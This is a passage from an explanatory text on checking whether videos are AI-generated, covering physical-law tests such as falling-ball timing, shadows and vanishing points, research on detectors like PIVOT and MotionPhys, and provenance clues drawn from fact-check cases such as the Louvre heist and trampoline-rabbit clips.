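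Habgood-Coote rejects the premise that recordings work like perception. He argues that viewers have always depended on the people who make, edit and distribute recordings, and on social norms that discourage those people from cheating. Similarly, a thermometer's readings are trustworthy only if people have designed and maintained it properly. If he is right, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable without turning video into a different kind of evidence.

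Habgood-Coote supports this with a history of faking. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He had made them by combining photographs of streets, posed actors and the heads of real Communards. Film-makers used toy boats to represent naval battles of the Spanish-American War in 1898, and newspapers routinely retouched photographs. Faking in the news declined after press photographers made accuracy part of their professional identity and began to use "faker" as an insult. Habgood-Coote concludes that anyone who thinks deepfakes destroy knowledge from video would have to be equally skeptical about recordings in general.

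Part of his case is out of date. In 2023 he described most deepfakes as "superbly janky" and stressed how much skill a good one required, but viewers in recent tests missed a large share of generated clips. His argument about norms doesn't depend on the quality of the fakes, but it is weaker for anonymous accounts, because nobody can dismiss them the way a newspaper could dismiss a photographer who faked a picture. He is more persuasive when he suggests that different sources can serve as checks on each other without any one of them being the foundation. Checking a clip against its context relies on this.

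### The argument for context

Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that whether people believe visual misinformation is not necessarily a matter of its technical quality. The main argument for checking context is that detection need not depend on technical quality either:

1. A public event leaves records apart from any one clip of it, such as other recordings, news reports, damage and weather data.
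2. A better generator makes a better picture, but it doesn't alter those records.
3. A clip of a public event that never happened will therefore conflict with the records, or lack the support that a real event would have, however good it looks.

Developers also have more incentive to fix visual flaws than implausible details. Everyone who uses a generator, honest or not, wants hands and faces to look right, so developers remove those flaws, but hardly anyone except a deceiver needs the shrubs at Evin to match the month of the strike.

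The argument applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Private events leave few records. When the event is real and only the footage is generated, as at Evin, the records will confirm the event, so the checker has to find a mismatch in the details. Even for invented public events, the argument relies on two further weak premises: that the checker knows the world well enough to recognize a conflict, and that the faker does not adapt.

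A checker with poor knowledge will misjudge how often real clips contain an oddity. Suppose a checker believes that something occurs in 0.1% of real clips and 10% of generated ones, but it occurs in 5% of real clips. The likelihood ratio is then 2 instead of 100, and at a base rate of one in five, the chance that the clip is generated is 33% instead of 96%. A checker can also miss a conflict altogether. Rini once saw a painting of a Greek temple at Agrigento in Sicily and felt that something was wrong with it. She had visited the place, but she realized that the painter had shown the temple from an impossible angle only when she looked up a photograph. Someone who had never been there would probably have noticed nothing.

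Fakers who adapt make the oddity rarer in generated clips. If it occurs in 0.5% of generated clips instead of 10%, and in 0.1% of real clips, the ratio of the two rates falls from 100 to 5. Finding the oddity would still raise the chance of a fake to 56%, but the check would catch only one generated clip in 200. Fakers have also long used accurate settings. Appert photographed the actual streets for his backgrounds, so checking his pictures against a map of Paris would have confirmed the location.

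## Testing the scene against physical law

A faker can look up the right street for a scene but has much less control over how a generator makes a ball fall. Physical law is also a stricter standard than human habit, because people in real videos often behave strangely but real balls never break the law of gravity. A true violation would therefore come close to proving that a clip is generated or altered. Violations are hard to establish, though, because a measurement error can make a real clip appear to break physical law. A physical test gives false alarms about as often as its measurements or assumptions are wrong.

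### Comparing two falls

An object dropped from rest falls a distance h = ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s² on Earth. To test a single fall against this formula, a checker needs the height in meters and the time in seconds. A video gives neither directly, because the number of pixels per meter depends on the lens and the object's distance from the camera, and someone may have slowed the footage down.

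Two falls in the same shot solve the problem. Dividing the formula for one ball by the formula for the other gives

h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)²

Gravity, the scale, and the frame rate all cancel out. The scale cancels because both heights have the same number of pixels per meter, and the frame rate cancels because the checker counts both times in frames of the same length.

Suppose one ball falls from 2 m and another from 1 m. Their fall times must have a ratio of √2, or about 1.41. If the falls last 28 and 24 frames, the ratio is only 1.17, which violates the law of free fall. Slow motion does not explain this. At 24 frames per second, a real 1 m fall takes about 11 frames, so a 24-frame fall could come from footage slowed to a little under half speed, but the 2 m fall should then last 34 frames. Even if the checker has miscounted each fall by a frame, the ratio is at most 29/23, or 1.26.

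The test assumes that both balls start from rest at the same distance from a steady camera, that air resistance is negligible and that the playback speed stays constant. It therefore doesn't work for balloons or feathers, or for a clip that switches to slow motion mid-fall. If the balls are dropped at the same moment, a variant of the test works even when the playback speed changes. Both balls must have fallen the same distance in any one frame, so when the ball dropped from 1 m lands, the other should be halfway down.

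A single falling object also allows a weaker check. An object dropped from rest covers distances in the ratio 1:3:5:7 over successive equal intervals of time. A checker who marks its position at a regular interval of frames should see the gaps widen in that pattern, whatever the scale. Equal gaps would mean the object was falling at a constant speed, which a brick never does in a short fall.

### Gravity in generated video

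In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025), Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues measured falls in clips from six generators. They rendered pictures of sports balls at heights between 0.5 and 4 m, gave each picture to a generator as the first frame, and tracked the ball as it fell. The average acceleration ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², which is closer to gravity on the Moon (1.6) than on Earth. Stating the exact height and ball size in the prompt did not reliably help.

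Slow falls alone would be poor evidence that a clip is AI-generated, since plenty of real footage is in slow motion. The researchers suggest that such footage in the training data is one reason generated objects fall slowly. To test whether a wrong playback speed explained everything, they estimated each generator's average slowdown from 30 clips and sped up another 45 to compensate. The average accelerations moved close to Earth's gravity, but individual clips from Veo 3 still ranged from 1.3 to 29.1 m/s², too wide a spread for a single correction per generator to fix.

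It was still possible that each clip had its own playback speed, which the two-ball test could rule out. For five of the generators, the researchers counted how many more frames the higher ball needed to cover the distance that the lower one fell. The difference should be zero. For Veo 3 it averaged 6.7 frames and ranged from 42 fewer to 28 more in individual clips, so two balls in the same clip were falling under different gravity.

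The researchers also showed that a developer could easily reduce this error. They trained a small add-on for the open generator Wan 5B on 100 rendered clips of single falling balls. Training took about six hours on two graphics processors. The average gravity in the generator's videos rose from 1.8 to 6.4 m/s². In the two-ball test, errors ranged from −35 to 30 frames before training and from −8 to 4 frames afterward, although none of the training clips contained two balls.

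### Eight laws in the laboratory

*Principia*, by Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), extends the method to eight kinds of motion. The group built matched ramps, springs and pendulums, released pairs of objects with mechanical guides, and kept only the recordings that met its conditions. It then used editing software to remove the apparatus from the first frames and vary some of the backgrounds, and gave the edited frames to six generators.

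For most of the tests, the law makes some quantity F equal for the two objects, and the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

For two blocks sliding down matching ramps, F is the arrival time, which should be the same for both because friction and gravity give them the same acceleration whatever their masses. Arrivals after 24 and 28 frames would score 1 − 4/52, or 0.92, so a four-frame gap lowers the score only slightly. For projectiles and collisions, the score is the share of scenes in which the object that should travel farther does.

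| Staged scene | What must hold | Real clips | Best generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls dropped from two heights | h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)² | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| The same balls rebounding | Each rises to the same fraction of its drop | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Light and heavy blocks on matching ramps | They arrive together | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Solid and hollow cylinders on matching ramps | The hollow one is slower by a fixed ratio | 0.94 | 0.78 |
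| Pendulums of two lengths | T₁/T₂ = √(l₁/l₂), where T is the time of one swing | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Two masses on identical springs | Stretch is proportional to mass | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Balls rolling off ramps from two heights | The higher one lands farther away | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Balls rolling into blocks | A higher start pushes a block farther, and a heavier block moves less | 1.00 | 0.07 |

No generator averaged more than 0.42 across the eight, although all six scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 14B scored highest, just ahead of Google's Gemini Omni Flash (0.41) and Veo 3.1 (0.38). Making a model larger did not reliably help. The larger version of Nvidia's Cosmos did better than the smaller one on friction and pendulums but worse on rebounds.

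These low averages exaggerate how far a typical generated object departs from the law. The group gave a clip zero if its objects failed to make even the basic movement, so the averages include clips of balls hovering in mid-air, which a viewer would notice without measuring anything. Omni's 0.85 on sliding blocks is more worrying for a checker, since many of its clips must have come very close to real ones.

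Thozhiyoor and colleagues did not test whether their ratios can detect fakes in everyday footage, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Slightly unequal ramps or a late release can produce the same mismatch as bad physics, which is why the group discarded so many of its own recordings. Such asymmetries are common in ordinary footage. When the researchers added artificial camera movement to real clips, seven of the eight scores barely changed, but a 10% sideways pan cut the projectile score from 1.00 to 0.42.

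The group also asked four vision-language models to judge whether clips obeyed a named law. The lawful clips were real or simulated, and the unlawful ones came from a physics simulator, so the models couldn't identify them by a video generator's visual artifacts. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right about 66% of the time. Another Gemini model and two versions of Qwen scored between 50 and 55%, close to guessing. Gemini 3 Flash did well on springs (90%) and sliding blocks (84%), but scored below 50% on rolling cylinders, where the correct difference in arrival time is small.

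### Choosing a law for each clip

Few videos contain two matched objects, so a practical detector has to work out which laws a scene allows it to check. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, built one that works in four steps:

1. Two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each write a caption describing the clip, without judging whether it is real.
2. Other software estimates physical quantities. It outlines the objects, reconstructs their positions in three dimensions, calculates their speed and acceleration, and records when each sound starts and how loud it is.
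3. GPT-5.5 reads the captions and the list of available measurements, but not their values, and selects about three laws that the measurements could test.
4. GPT-5.5 compares the values with each law and marks it as supported, violated or uncertain. It does this three times, and the majority verdict decides whether the clip counts as generated.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly, accepted a generated clip of a ball bouncing on a table as real because the path, shadow and sound all seemed right. PIVOT measured the rebound height rising from 0.64 to 0.75 m between the fourth and sixth bounces, although a ball that nobody pushes loses energy at each bounce. The time between bounce sounds also grew from 533 to 631 milliseconds, when it should have shortened.

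The rise is the evidence here, since the heights are rough estimates. On Earth, a rebound to 0.75 m takes about 780 milliseconds, longer than any of those gaps. Zheng and colleagues accept that measurements from a single camera are too inaccurate for such comparisons, so PIVOT mostly checks order, timing and trends. It checks whether each bounce is lower than the last, and does not try to confirm that gravity is 9.8 m/s².

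The researchers tested PIVOT on short clips of nine kinds of event, including coin drops, slingshots and carts on ramps. They generated the fakes from the first frames of the real clips, using Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 Fast. PIVOT classified 70% of clips correctly when the fakes came from Seedance and 72% when they came from Veo, compared with 54% and 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap was much smaller in F1, a score that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct. PIVOT scored 64% and 66%, compared with 60% and 63% for Gemini.

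The two measures differ because F1 gives no credit for recognizing real clips. Together, the published figures are enough to work out the number of clips behind them:

| Method | Seedance clips caught (of 99) | Veo clips caught (of 91) | Real clips flagged (of 103) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIVOT | 54 | 52 | 15 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 72 | 64 | 1.2 |
| D3 | 38 | 33 | 9 | 4.3 |

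Gemini detected more fakes than PIVOT, but only because it labeled most clips fake, including 62% of the real ones. A flag from PIVOT is much better evidence that a clip is fake. If one clip in five is generated, a clip that PIVOT flags has about a 49% chance of being generated, and a clip that it passes has an 11% chance.

PIVOT compares less favorably with D3, which measures how the content changes from frame to frame. D3 doesn't identify any particular law, yet its flags were about as reliable as PIVOT's. D3 raised only nine false alarms and PIVOT 15, so the difference between their ratios of fakes caught to false alarms could easily be chance. PIVOT caught 50% more fakes, however, and it gives a reason that a person can check, such as a loud knock before the ball has touched anything.

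PIVOT's accuracy varied widely by type of event. Across the whole collection, it was right about 79% of the time on objects sliding or rolling down a slope, which stay in view long enough for repeated measurements. Its accuracy fell below 50% on deflating balloons, because a balloon changes shape gradually and its outline is hard to measure. It detected 13 of 22 coin drops from Veo but only 3 of 26 from Seedance, which usually matched the first clink to the moment of impact. Much of PIVOT's evidence comes from such timing and would be lost if somebody replaced the sound with music.

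Better measurement raised accuracy considerably. When the researchers removed the improved object outlines and the corrections for depth and lens, accuracy fell to 60% on Seedance and 63% on Veo, even though the same language model still applied the same kinds of physical law.

### Detectors that borrow from physics

Some detectors have physics in their description without testing a law of motion. Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection*, based their detector, NSG-VD, on an equation from fluid mechanics:

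∂p/∂t + ∇·(pv) = 0

For a fluid of density p and velocity v, this means that the amount of fluid in any place changes only by what flows in or out. In NSG-VD, p is the probability of a frame's contents, which changes as the video plays. The detector calculates how sharply that probability would change if the pixels changed slightly, then divides this by how fast the probability changes over time. A diffusion model supplies the estimates. NSG-VD flags a clip if its result differs too much from the results for a reference set of real videos.

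Probability is conserved in fake videos too. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the conservation equation as universal, true of any probability distribution that changes over time, so a clip of a ball that bounces higher each time doesn't violate it. NSG-VD tests whether a clip statistically resembles real footage, and a trace left by a generator could determine the result.

On ten sets of generated clips, including some from the first Sora, NSG-VD reached an AUROC of 96%. The part that measures sensitivity to the pixels reached 92% by itself, while the part that measures change over time reached only 79%, even though errors of motion can appear only over time. In PIVOT's test, NSG-VD flagged 32 of the 190 generated clips (17%) and 20 of the 103 real ones (19%).

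*MotionPhys* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a test of motion. It follows many small points through 48 frames and measures how sharply each point's path bends, how fast its direction turns, and how fast its acceleration changes (jerk). A trained classifier then uses 504 summary statistics to label the clip. On the GenBuster++ benchmark, the method caught 72.8% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of real clips, a likelihood ratio of 4.6.

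However, real objects have no fixed limit on bending or jerk, and a shaky hand adds plenty of both. The classifier learns how points usually move in real footage and in the fakes it trained on. After training on clips from one generator, Open-Sora, its AUROC was above 99% on some others but only 60% on Wan 2.1. Its average of 84.8% was barely higher than the 84.1% of X3D, an ordinary video classifier with no physics in its design.

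He and colleagues argue that generated motion looks right over a few frames and goes wrong over a complete action. But accuracy was almost the same with only short paths, each covering a sixth of the sampled frames (76.4%), as with paths covering half of them (76.6%). MotionPhys also does not account for depth or contact between objects, so it cannot detect whether a ball changed direction because somebody kicked it.

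To determine what such detectors measure, one could run them on *Principia*'s simulated clips. A detector of bad physics should separate the simulations that obey physical law from those that break it, while a detector of generator traces should score no better than chance, because no video generator made any of the clips. Both kinds of detector can be useful, but the traces are likely to change with the next generator.

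### Shadows, reflections and parallel edges

Shadows allow a test on a single frame. Light travels in straight lines, so a point on a shadow, the point on the object that casts it and the light source all lie on one line. A camera with little lens distortion keeps straight lines straight in the picture. A line drawn in the picture from a shadow point through the matching object point must therefore pass through the light's projection, which is where the light appears or would appear if the picture were larger. If there is only one light, all such lines meet there.

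Suppose a checker measures positions in a frame as pixels across and down from the top left corner. One post has its tip at (200, 500) and the end of its shadow at (100, 700). Another has its tip at (800, 500) and the end of its shadow at (900, 700). Lines drawn from the end of each shadow through the tip of its post meet at (500, −100), which puts the sun 100 pixels above the top edge of the frame. A man's shadow ends at (600, 700), so the top of his head should be on the line from there to the sun, at (575, 500). If it is at (640, 500) instead, the line from his shadow through his head passes 260 pixels to the right of the sun, and one light cannot have cast all three shadows.

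When the sun is behind the camera, lines drawn from points on objects through the matching points on their shadows meet where the camera's own shadow would fall. When the sun is directly to one side, the lines are parallel. In a video from a fixed camera, a walking person provides a new line in every frame, and all of them should meet at the same point. The sun's position can also help date a clip if the location is known.

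Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped turn this geometry into a practical tool. It is often hard to tell which point on a round head cast a given point of shadow. In *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (2013), Kee, O'Brien and Farid therefore had the user draw a wedge from the shadow point that covers every candidate. The light must lie where all the wedges overlap, and if there is no such region, the shadows are inconsistent with a single light. A real scene with several lamps or a strong reflection from a window would break the assumption of a single light.

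Parallel edges follow a similar rule. A simple camera with focal length f records a scene point (X, Y, Z) at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture. Along an edge with direction (a, b, c), the recorded position approaches (fa/c, fb/c) as the edge recedes. This limit doesn't depend on where the edge starts, so all edges with the same direction converge at one vanishing point. Two parallel rows of windows on a flat wall should therefore converge at the same point.

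Flat mirrors allow a related check. The line from any point to its reflection is at right angles to the mirror, so all such lines are parallel in the scene and share a vanishing point in the picture.

Generated still images can fail these tests. *ControlVP* (2025) shows a building whose parallel outlines converge at different points, and presents a tool that lets users correct this. Thozhiyoor and colleagues cite a finding by Sarkar and colleagues that diffusion models systematically get shadows and vanishing points wrong. In 2022 Farid examined perspective and lighting in images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, reasoning that such generators contain no explicit model of the scene's geometry.

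Image detectors have begun to include similar checks. *ClueAegis* (2026) has a shadow test that first uses separate software to extract the shadows and outline the objects. *AIGI-Holmes* (2025) relies on written instructions to an AI model, including the advice that parallel lines failing to converge may indicate a generated image. Taken literally, this advice would cause false alarms, because when c is zero in the formula above, the edges run parallel to the picture and never converge, as with the sides of a tower photographed straight on.

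### Measurement and impression

People are poor at noticing these errors without drawing the lines. *Can People Detect Errors in Shadows and Reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade, Farid and Watson, 2019) reports seven experiments in which participants judged images with correct or altered shadows and reflections. Participants did better as the errors grew larger, but still performed poorly overall.

Correct shadows can also look wrong. For decades, people argued that the photograph of Lee Harvey Oswald holding a rifle in his backyard was fake, partly because the shadows on his face and on the ground seemed to come from different directions. Farid built a three-dimensional model of the scene and found that a single light explained both. So shadows that look wrong are weak evidence that a video is generated unless someone has measured them.

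This also makes viewers' ratings of generators hard to interpret. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had 459 people rate 2,000 clips from eight generators on how well they followed particular physical laws, using a scale of 1 to 5. Every generator scored higher on optics than on the motion of solid objects. Veo 3.1, for example, scored 3.69 on optics and 3.12 on motion. Generators may be better at light than at motion, but Nightingale's results suggest that the raters may instead have overlooked optical errors.

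Precise numbers can make a bad assumption look rigorous. For example, the two-ball formula gives an exact but invalid result when the objects are at different distances from the camera. Before treating a violation as strong evidence, a checker should repeat the measurement on other frames and look for an ordinary cause, such as a second lamp, a change of playback speed or a hidden push. Running the same test on real clips of similar scenes also helps, because it shows how often the test gives false alarms.

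### Clips with nothing to measure

Many misleading videos don't offer a physical test. A video of a politician speaking at a desk has no falling object to measure. Studio lighting usually comes from several directions, and overcast days produce no sharp shadows. Smoke, crowds and water obey physical laws, but a checker cannot reduce them to a simple ratio. *Principia* leaves out fluids and soft objects, and PIVOT's trouble with balloons suggests that soft shapes are difficult even for a system designed to measure them.

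Other clips pass these tests because they animate a real photograph. The Evin Prison video was made this way, so the shadows and perspective of its buildings were likely to be right. In such clips, it makes more sense to examine what the generator added, such as people who walk into the shot, new shadows, or parts of a building that appear when the camera moves.

If a clip contains nothing to measure, the estimated probability that it is generated should not change. The lack of a violation should not count as a pass, because nothing was tested.

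### Generators' progress

Video generators still made large physical errors in late 2026. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten generators household scenes, such as a book sliding into a can, with stated values for gravity, friction or speed. They then adjusted these values in a simulator until the motion matched the generated clip as closely as possible. On physically correct videos, this method recovered gravity with an error of 3.6%. Every generator's errors were more than ten times as large as those for correct videos.

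That comparison makes generators' errors look larger than a checker would usually find them. The prompts specified gravity ranging from the Moon's to more than twice Earth's, so a generator could fail simply by ignoring the instruction. When the prompt specified lunar gravity, one clip from MiniMax-H3 matched a value of 11.8 m/s², which is far too high for the Moon but only 20% too high for Earth, where most forgers would set their scenes.

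The order of events is more relevant to ordinary fakes. For example, a can should not start to topple before the book reaches it. In correct videos, the method found the right order for 99% of object pairs. The figure ranged from 1% to 28% for nine generators and was 54% for MiniMax-H3, though pairs in which an object never moved also counted as failures. A checker can spot an effect that comes before its cause by looking carefully at the frames, without needing a scale or formula.

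Li and colleagues also produced 72,000 simulated videos for training. Training a generator on them reduced its errors, even for types of interaction it had not seen. This result and the improvement from 100 clips of falling balls suggest that physical errors persist largely because developers have not yet trained specifically against them. Developers now have a commercial reason to do so, since many hope to use video generators as simulators for robots and other machines, and those simulators would need accurate motion. Physical errors are therefore likely to disappear sooner than mistakes about particular places and dates.

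## Who filmed it, why, and at what cost

Even when a clip contains nothing to measure, a checker can ask how it came to exist. If it is real, a person or device recorded it, and anyone in uniform worked for an institution with its own equipment and rules. In The Week's *Separating the real from the fake*, Princeton computer scientist Zhuang Liu says anything "not plausible in the real world" is obviously AI-generated, such as a horse on the moon or a chair made of avocado. He calls these the easiest case. Most misleading clips show something that could have happened, so a checker needs narrower questions.

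| Question | What a real clip tends to show | What a fake tends to show | How the question misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was filming, from where, and why already? | A spot a person could reach and a reason to film | An ideal view that begins just in time | People trim the dull start before posting |
| Would a security camera be there? | A view of a door, till or yard, with the action often half out of frame | Action in the middle of the frame under an imitation time stamp | Owners post only the moments their cameras caught well |
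| Do uniforms, procedures and equipment match? | Details that match other pictures of the institution | Generic details, or details from another country | Institutions change their kit, and several may work in one place |
| Who paid for the set, animals, vehicles or crowd? | A payer with a reason, or an event that happened anyway | A costly scene with no likely payer | Advertisers and hobbyists don't need income from views |
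| Who gains from posting it? | A witness, a victim or a news outlet | An account that depends on views | The same accounts also repost genuine footage |

### Where the camera stood

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined a video of eight floods. Rita Singh, a research professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that all eight scenes had exactly the same camera angle, with no panning and none of the tiny jitter of a real camera. A tripod could explain why any one scene was steady, but not why people at eight different floods all chose the same view.

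Repetition also gave away a popular type of dog rescue video. In the usual version, a man waits with his dog at what looks like a New York subway station. The dog jumps onto the tracks for no obvious reason, the man follows, and both escape just ahead of a train. In *Videos Of Rescued Dogs Don't Track With Reality* (2026), the fact-checking site Lead Stories found the storylines, angles and behavior so similar that the makers had probably used the same prompt or a close variant. Someone who saw only one clip would have had much less evidence that it was fake, since stations have cameras and narrow escapes happen.

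A clip that resembles a series of fakes may be the real video they copied. According to The Iowa Source's *Is It a Fake?*, a run of generated videos of cats chasing off bears and mountain lions began with a verified video of a cat in Tennessee.

The fact that someone was already filming when an accident happened is weaker evidence of fakery than it seems, because people can only post the accidents they recorded. The reason they were filming may also have been clear in footage that was later cut. On October 13, 2026, Donald Trump posted a 24-second montage of five animal attacks. Lead Stories' *FAKE Animal Attack Videos Posted By Trump In Truth Social Montage* (2026) reports that three clips were AI-generated and one showed a documented incident from 2018. The fifth, which Lead Stories could not verify, showed a man struggling to escape three large lion cubs.

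A viewer of the five seconds Trump used might wonder who would film this and not help. A 15-second copy from December 2022 shows at least four young people in the enclosure and at least two more recording on their phones. That makes the filming much easier to understand, and no public generator could have made such a convincing clip in 2022. Checkers should look for the longest copy before relying heavily on how the filming began.

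### Security cameras

A security camera is always on and nobody has to hold it, so presenting a video as security footage explains both who filmed it and why. It also explains poor picture quality. Director and AI consultant Jeremy Carrasco says AI is good at imitating the low-quality footage people expect from security, body and doorbell cameras, according to Wide Open Spaces.

The theft of jewels from the Louvre on October 19, 2025 shows how hard it can be to say what a camera would have recorded. Several supposed security videos appeared within days. Malashenko (2025), in *Viral Clip Does NOT Show October 2025 Louvre Break-In*, examined one in which the robbers smash the display cases and run away without taking anything. They wear orange vests, although French media had reported a yellow one. Goldhamer and Orsini, in *AI-generated clip of Louvre jewel heist spreads online*, describe another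 clip with neither mistake, in which thieves in yellow vests put an item into a black bag.

The museum's director, Laurence des Cars, told the French Senate that the only camera over the gallery faced west and had missed the balcony where the thieves broke in, Global News reported. Investigators from the culture ministry later found that one of two cameras near the entry point had recorded the thieves, according to Far Out's *Louvre security cameras captured heist in action despite claims from museum’s director*. A checker relying on des Cars's statement might reasonably have concluded that any footage of the break-in was fake. If the director could be wrong about the museum's cameras, an outsider's guess about where cameras ought to be is very weak evidence that a video is fake.

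Asking how the recording reached the public is often more useful. In February 2026 a video circulated as police-recovered footage of the moment Nancy Guthrie, the mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home in Arizona. Miller (2026), in *Video Is NOT Police-Recovered Footage Of Street At 'Exact moment'*, pointed out that the sheriff had not released any security footage collected by investigators. This was good evidence against the caption, but it did not mean that no camera had caught anything. A doorbell video from the same case showed a masked, armed suspect, and Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, described it as the latest surveillance footage to drive a major news story.

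Viewers can also check the text that a camera prints over the picture against genuine examples. Miller (2026) points out in *Video Does NOT Really Show Local Officer Ordering Driver* that the font of a time stamp did not match the one on real body cameras made by Axon. A clip of a huge bull shark beside a dock in Cape Coral, Florida, had a date, a time and map coordinates in the corner, but also the name of a social media channel, The Abyss Archives, which Lead Stories' *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026) calls uncharacteristic of security footage. However, somebody reposting a real recording might also add a channel name, and a careful forger can leave it out or copy the right font. In both cases, the people who posted the videos had openly labeled them as AI.

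### Rabbits on a trampoline

Asking who filmed a video, why, and at what cost may not expose a fake if every answer is innocent. In July 2025, an AI-generated clip appeared to show rabbits bouncing on a backyard trampoline at night, with a caption that began "Just checked the home security cam". It had 57 million views on TikTok within a day, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (2025), and PetaPixel's *People Are Falling for an AI Video of Bunnies Bouncing* (2025) soon put the figure above 200 million. 404 Media's *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis of Confidence on TikTok* describes the people it fooled as a generation who thought they were immune to such tricks.

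Many homes have a camera facing the yard. It would have been running all night without anyone holding it, and a grainy picture is normal. The scene needed no set or crew, only a trampoline, which many families own. No institution appears in the video. The person who posted it gained attention, but a homeowner posting real footage would have gained it too.

That leaves the rabbits' behavior. The State of Maryland's *Is That Real?*, a guide to fake wildlife videos, suggests looking for other footage or writing about the same behavior, since anything that happens in nature has probably left some. It also notes that these rabbits were unusually blond for wild ones. Both points justify some doubt, but a viewer would have been wrong to assume that wild animals don't play on trampolines. Fast Company's *AI can now fake the videos we trust most* recounts that Storyful, a company that verifies video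 for newsrooms, had authenticated a security-camera clip of a coyote on one.

Lead Stories settled the matter by inspecting the footage. Five seconds in, one of six rabbits jumps and merges into its neighbor, and another changes shape near the end. For this clip, visual inspection was clearly more reliable than reasoning about the scenario. But if the maker had regenerated the scene until these flaws were gone, a checker would have had little evidence beyond how unusual the scenario was.

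### Uniforms, procedures and equipment

Videos of institutions offer more details to check, because police forces and government offices have standard clothing, signs and rules. The main example in *Three ways to avoid being fooled by AI slop* (Montaña-Niño and Thomson, 2026) is a Facebook reel from an account called Real Talk Hub. It appears to show Australian police stopping migrants at an airport and sending them back. A long stream of passengers moves to and from a plane while an officer takes notes on a clipboard.

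The reel contains few facts to check. The airline's name seems to start with "P", but the rest is out of frame, so nobody can ask the airline about the flight. Overlaid text hides most of the horizon, and the background is blurred. These features are only weak evidence of a fake, because a real vertical phone video could easily cut off an airline's name, and people often put text over real clips. They mainly hide details that might have exposed a fake.

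The vests were more informative because they looked different from those in verified press photographs of the Australian Federal Police. A checker would first need to rule out older vests and those of other agencies, especially since the Australian Border Force, not the police, normally handles immigration at the country's airports. That division of work is itself a reason to doubt the scene. Montaña-Niño and Thomson also found ordinary visual artifacts. Passengers changed shape in line, and white strips inexplicably stayed behind when the officer pulled a sheet from the clipboard with one hand.

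They concluded from these clues together that the reel was AI-generated. The account was less useful as evidence, since it was about five years old and had a "verified" badge, which Facebook now sells.

Other fake clips about Australia contained similar mistakes. The New Daily (2026) noticed protesters with placards about stopping the boats and closing migrant hotels, although boat arrivals had dropped sharply after 2013 and the hotels were no longer central to the debate. In another clip, a vertical black-and-white sign read "Centrelink", the government's social service agency, but AAP FactCheck found that it did not match the branding on the agency's offices. The sign is better evidence than the placards because a government office has little reason to put up a sign in the wrong style, while real protesters can use slogans that are ten years out of date.

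Checking whether a scene matches real procedures is less useful when the fake exaggerates something that really happens. One set of clips showed heavily armed Australian border officers confronting boats at sea. Australia does turn boats back under its Operation Sovereign Borders policy, so a viewer who looked this up would have found partial support for the scene. Full Fact's *AI-generated videos of heavily armed Australian border force at sea* instead relies on distorted faces and an invisible Google watermark to identify the clips as AI-generated.

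### What the scene would have cost

When convincing fakes were expensive to make, an expensive-looking scene was some evidence that a video was real. Faking a video of a crowd running from a burning skyscraper would have required extras, visual effects and skilled editors, and would probably have earned very little. A witness to a real fire could film the same scene on a phone for free. According to Just Security, people can now fabricate such scenes for as little as $20 a month, so an expensive-looking scene is no longer evidence that the video is real.

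A clip of a scene that would be expensive to stage has three possible explanations: a model generated it, somebody paid to stage it, or a camera recorded something that would have happened anyway. If staging it would have cost far more than anyone could gain from the video, staging is unlikely, but this doesn't rule out a chance recording.

Suppose that, of 100 clips of costly scenes, 20 are AI-generated, 70 are chance recordings and 10 are staged. Ruling out staging leaves 90 clips and raises the chance that a clip is generated only from 20% to 22%. If instead nobody could have come across the scene by accident, only the 20 generated and 10 staged clips remain, and the chance is 67%. Ruling out staging too leaves generation as the only explanation. The argument from cost is therefore strong only for scenes that nobody could have filmed by chance.

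Fake behind-the-scenes videos of film sets fit this condition well. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE VFX Behind-the-Scenes Footage Is Just Clickbait Effect*, describes miniature cities under lighting rigs, with explosions, wave pools and large crews operating cameras on booms and tracks. Someone would need a reason to build such a set. A studio might pay for one, but then there should be a film that the checker can identify. One of the TikTok accounts, @behind_the_vfx, had posted animated fruit characters before it turned to miniatures, so its owner is unlikely to run a film studio. Thompson also found that a truck's cab vanished after a crash and that the crew members looked identical.

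The same reasoning fails badly on chance recordings. Asking "who could afford to do that?" about an accident confuses the cost of the event with the cost of filming it. A collapsing crane may destroy millions of dollars' worth of property, but the person filming it doesn't pay for the damage.

Advertisements are another exception. A car company might spend a fortune dropping a car from a helicopter in the hope of selling cars, regardless of what the video earns from views. A stunt performer may have a sponsor or already own the equipment. In both cases, the checker should compare the cost with everything the payer stood to gain. Advertisers usually want to be recognized, but someone may have cropped the logo out of a copy.

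Hobbyists' videos are harder to judge because their makers may not expect to make money. Somebody who has spent ten years building a model railway in a garage can post an elaborate scene to a few dozen viewers. A checker who looked only at costs and earnings would call it fake. Hobbyists can often show earlier stages of the work or film the same model from another side, so it makes sense to ask before deciding.

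### What a generated clip earns

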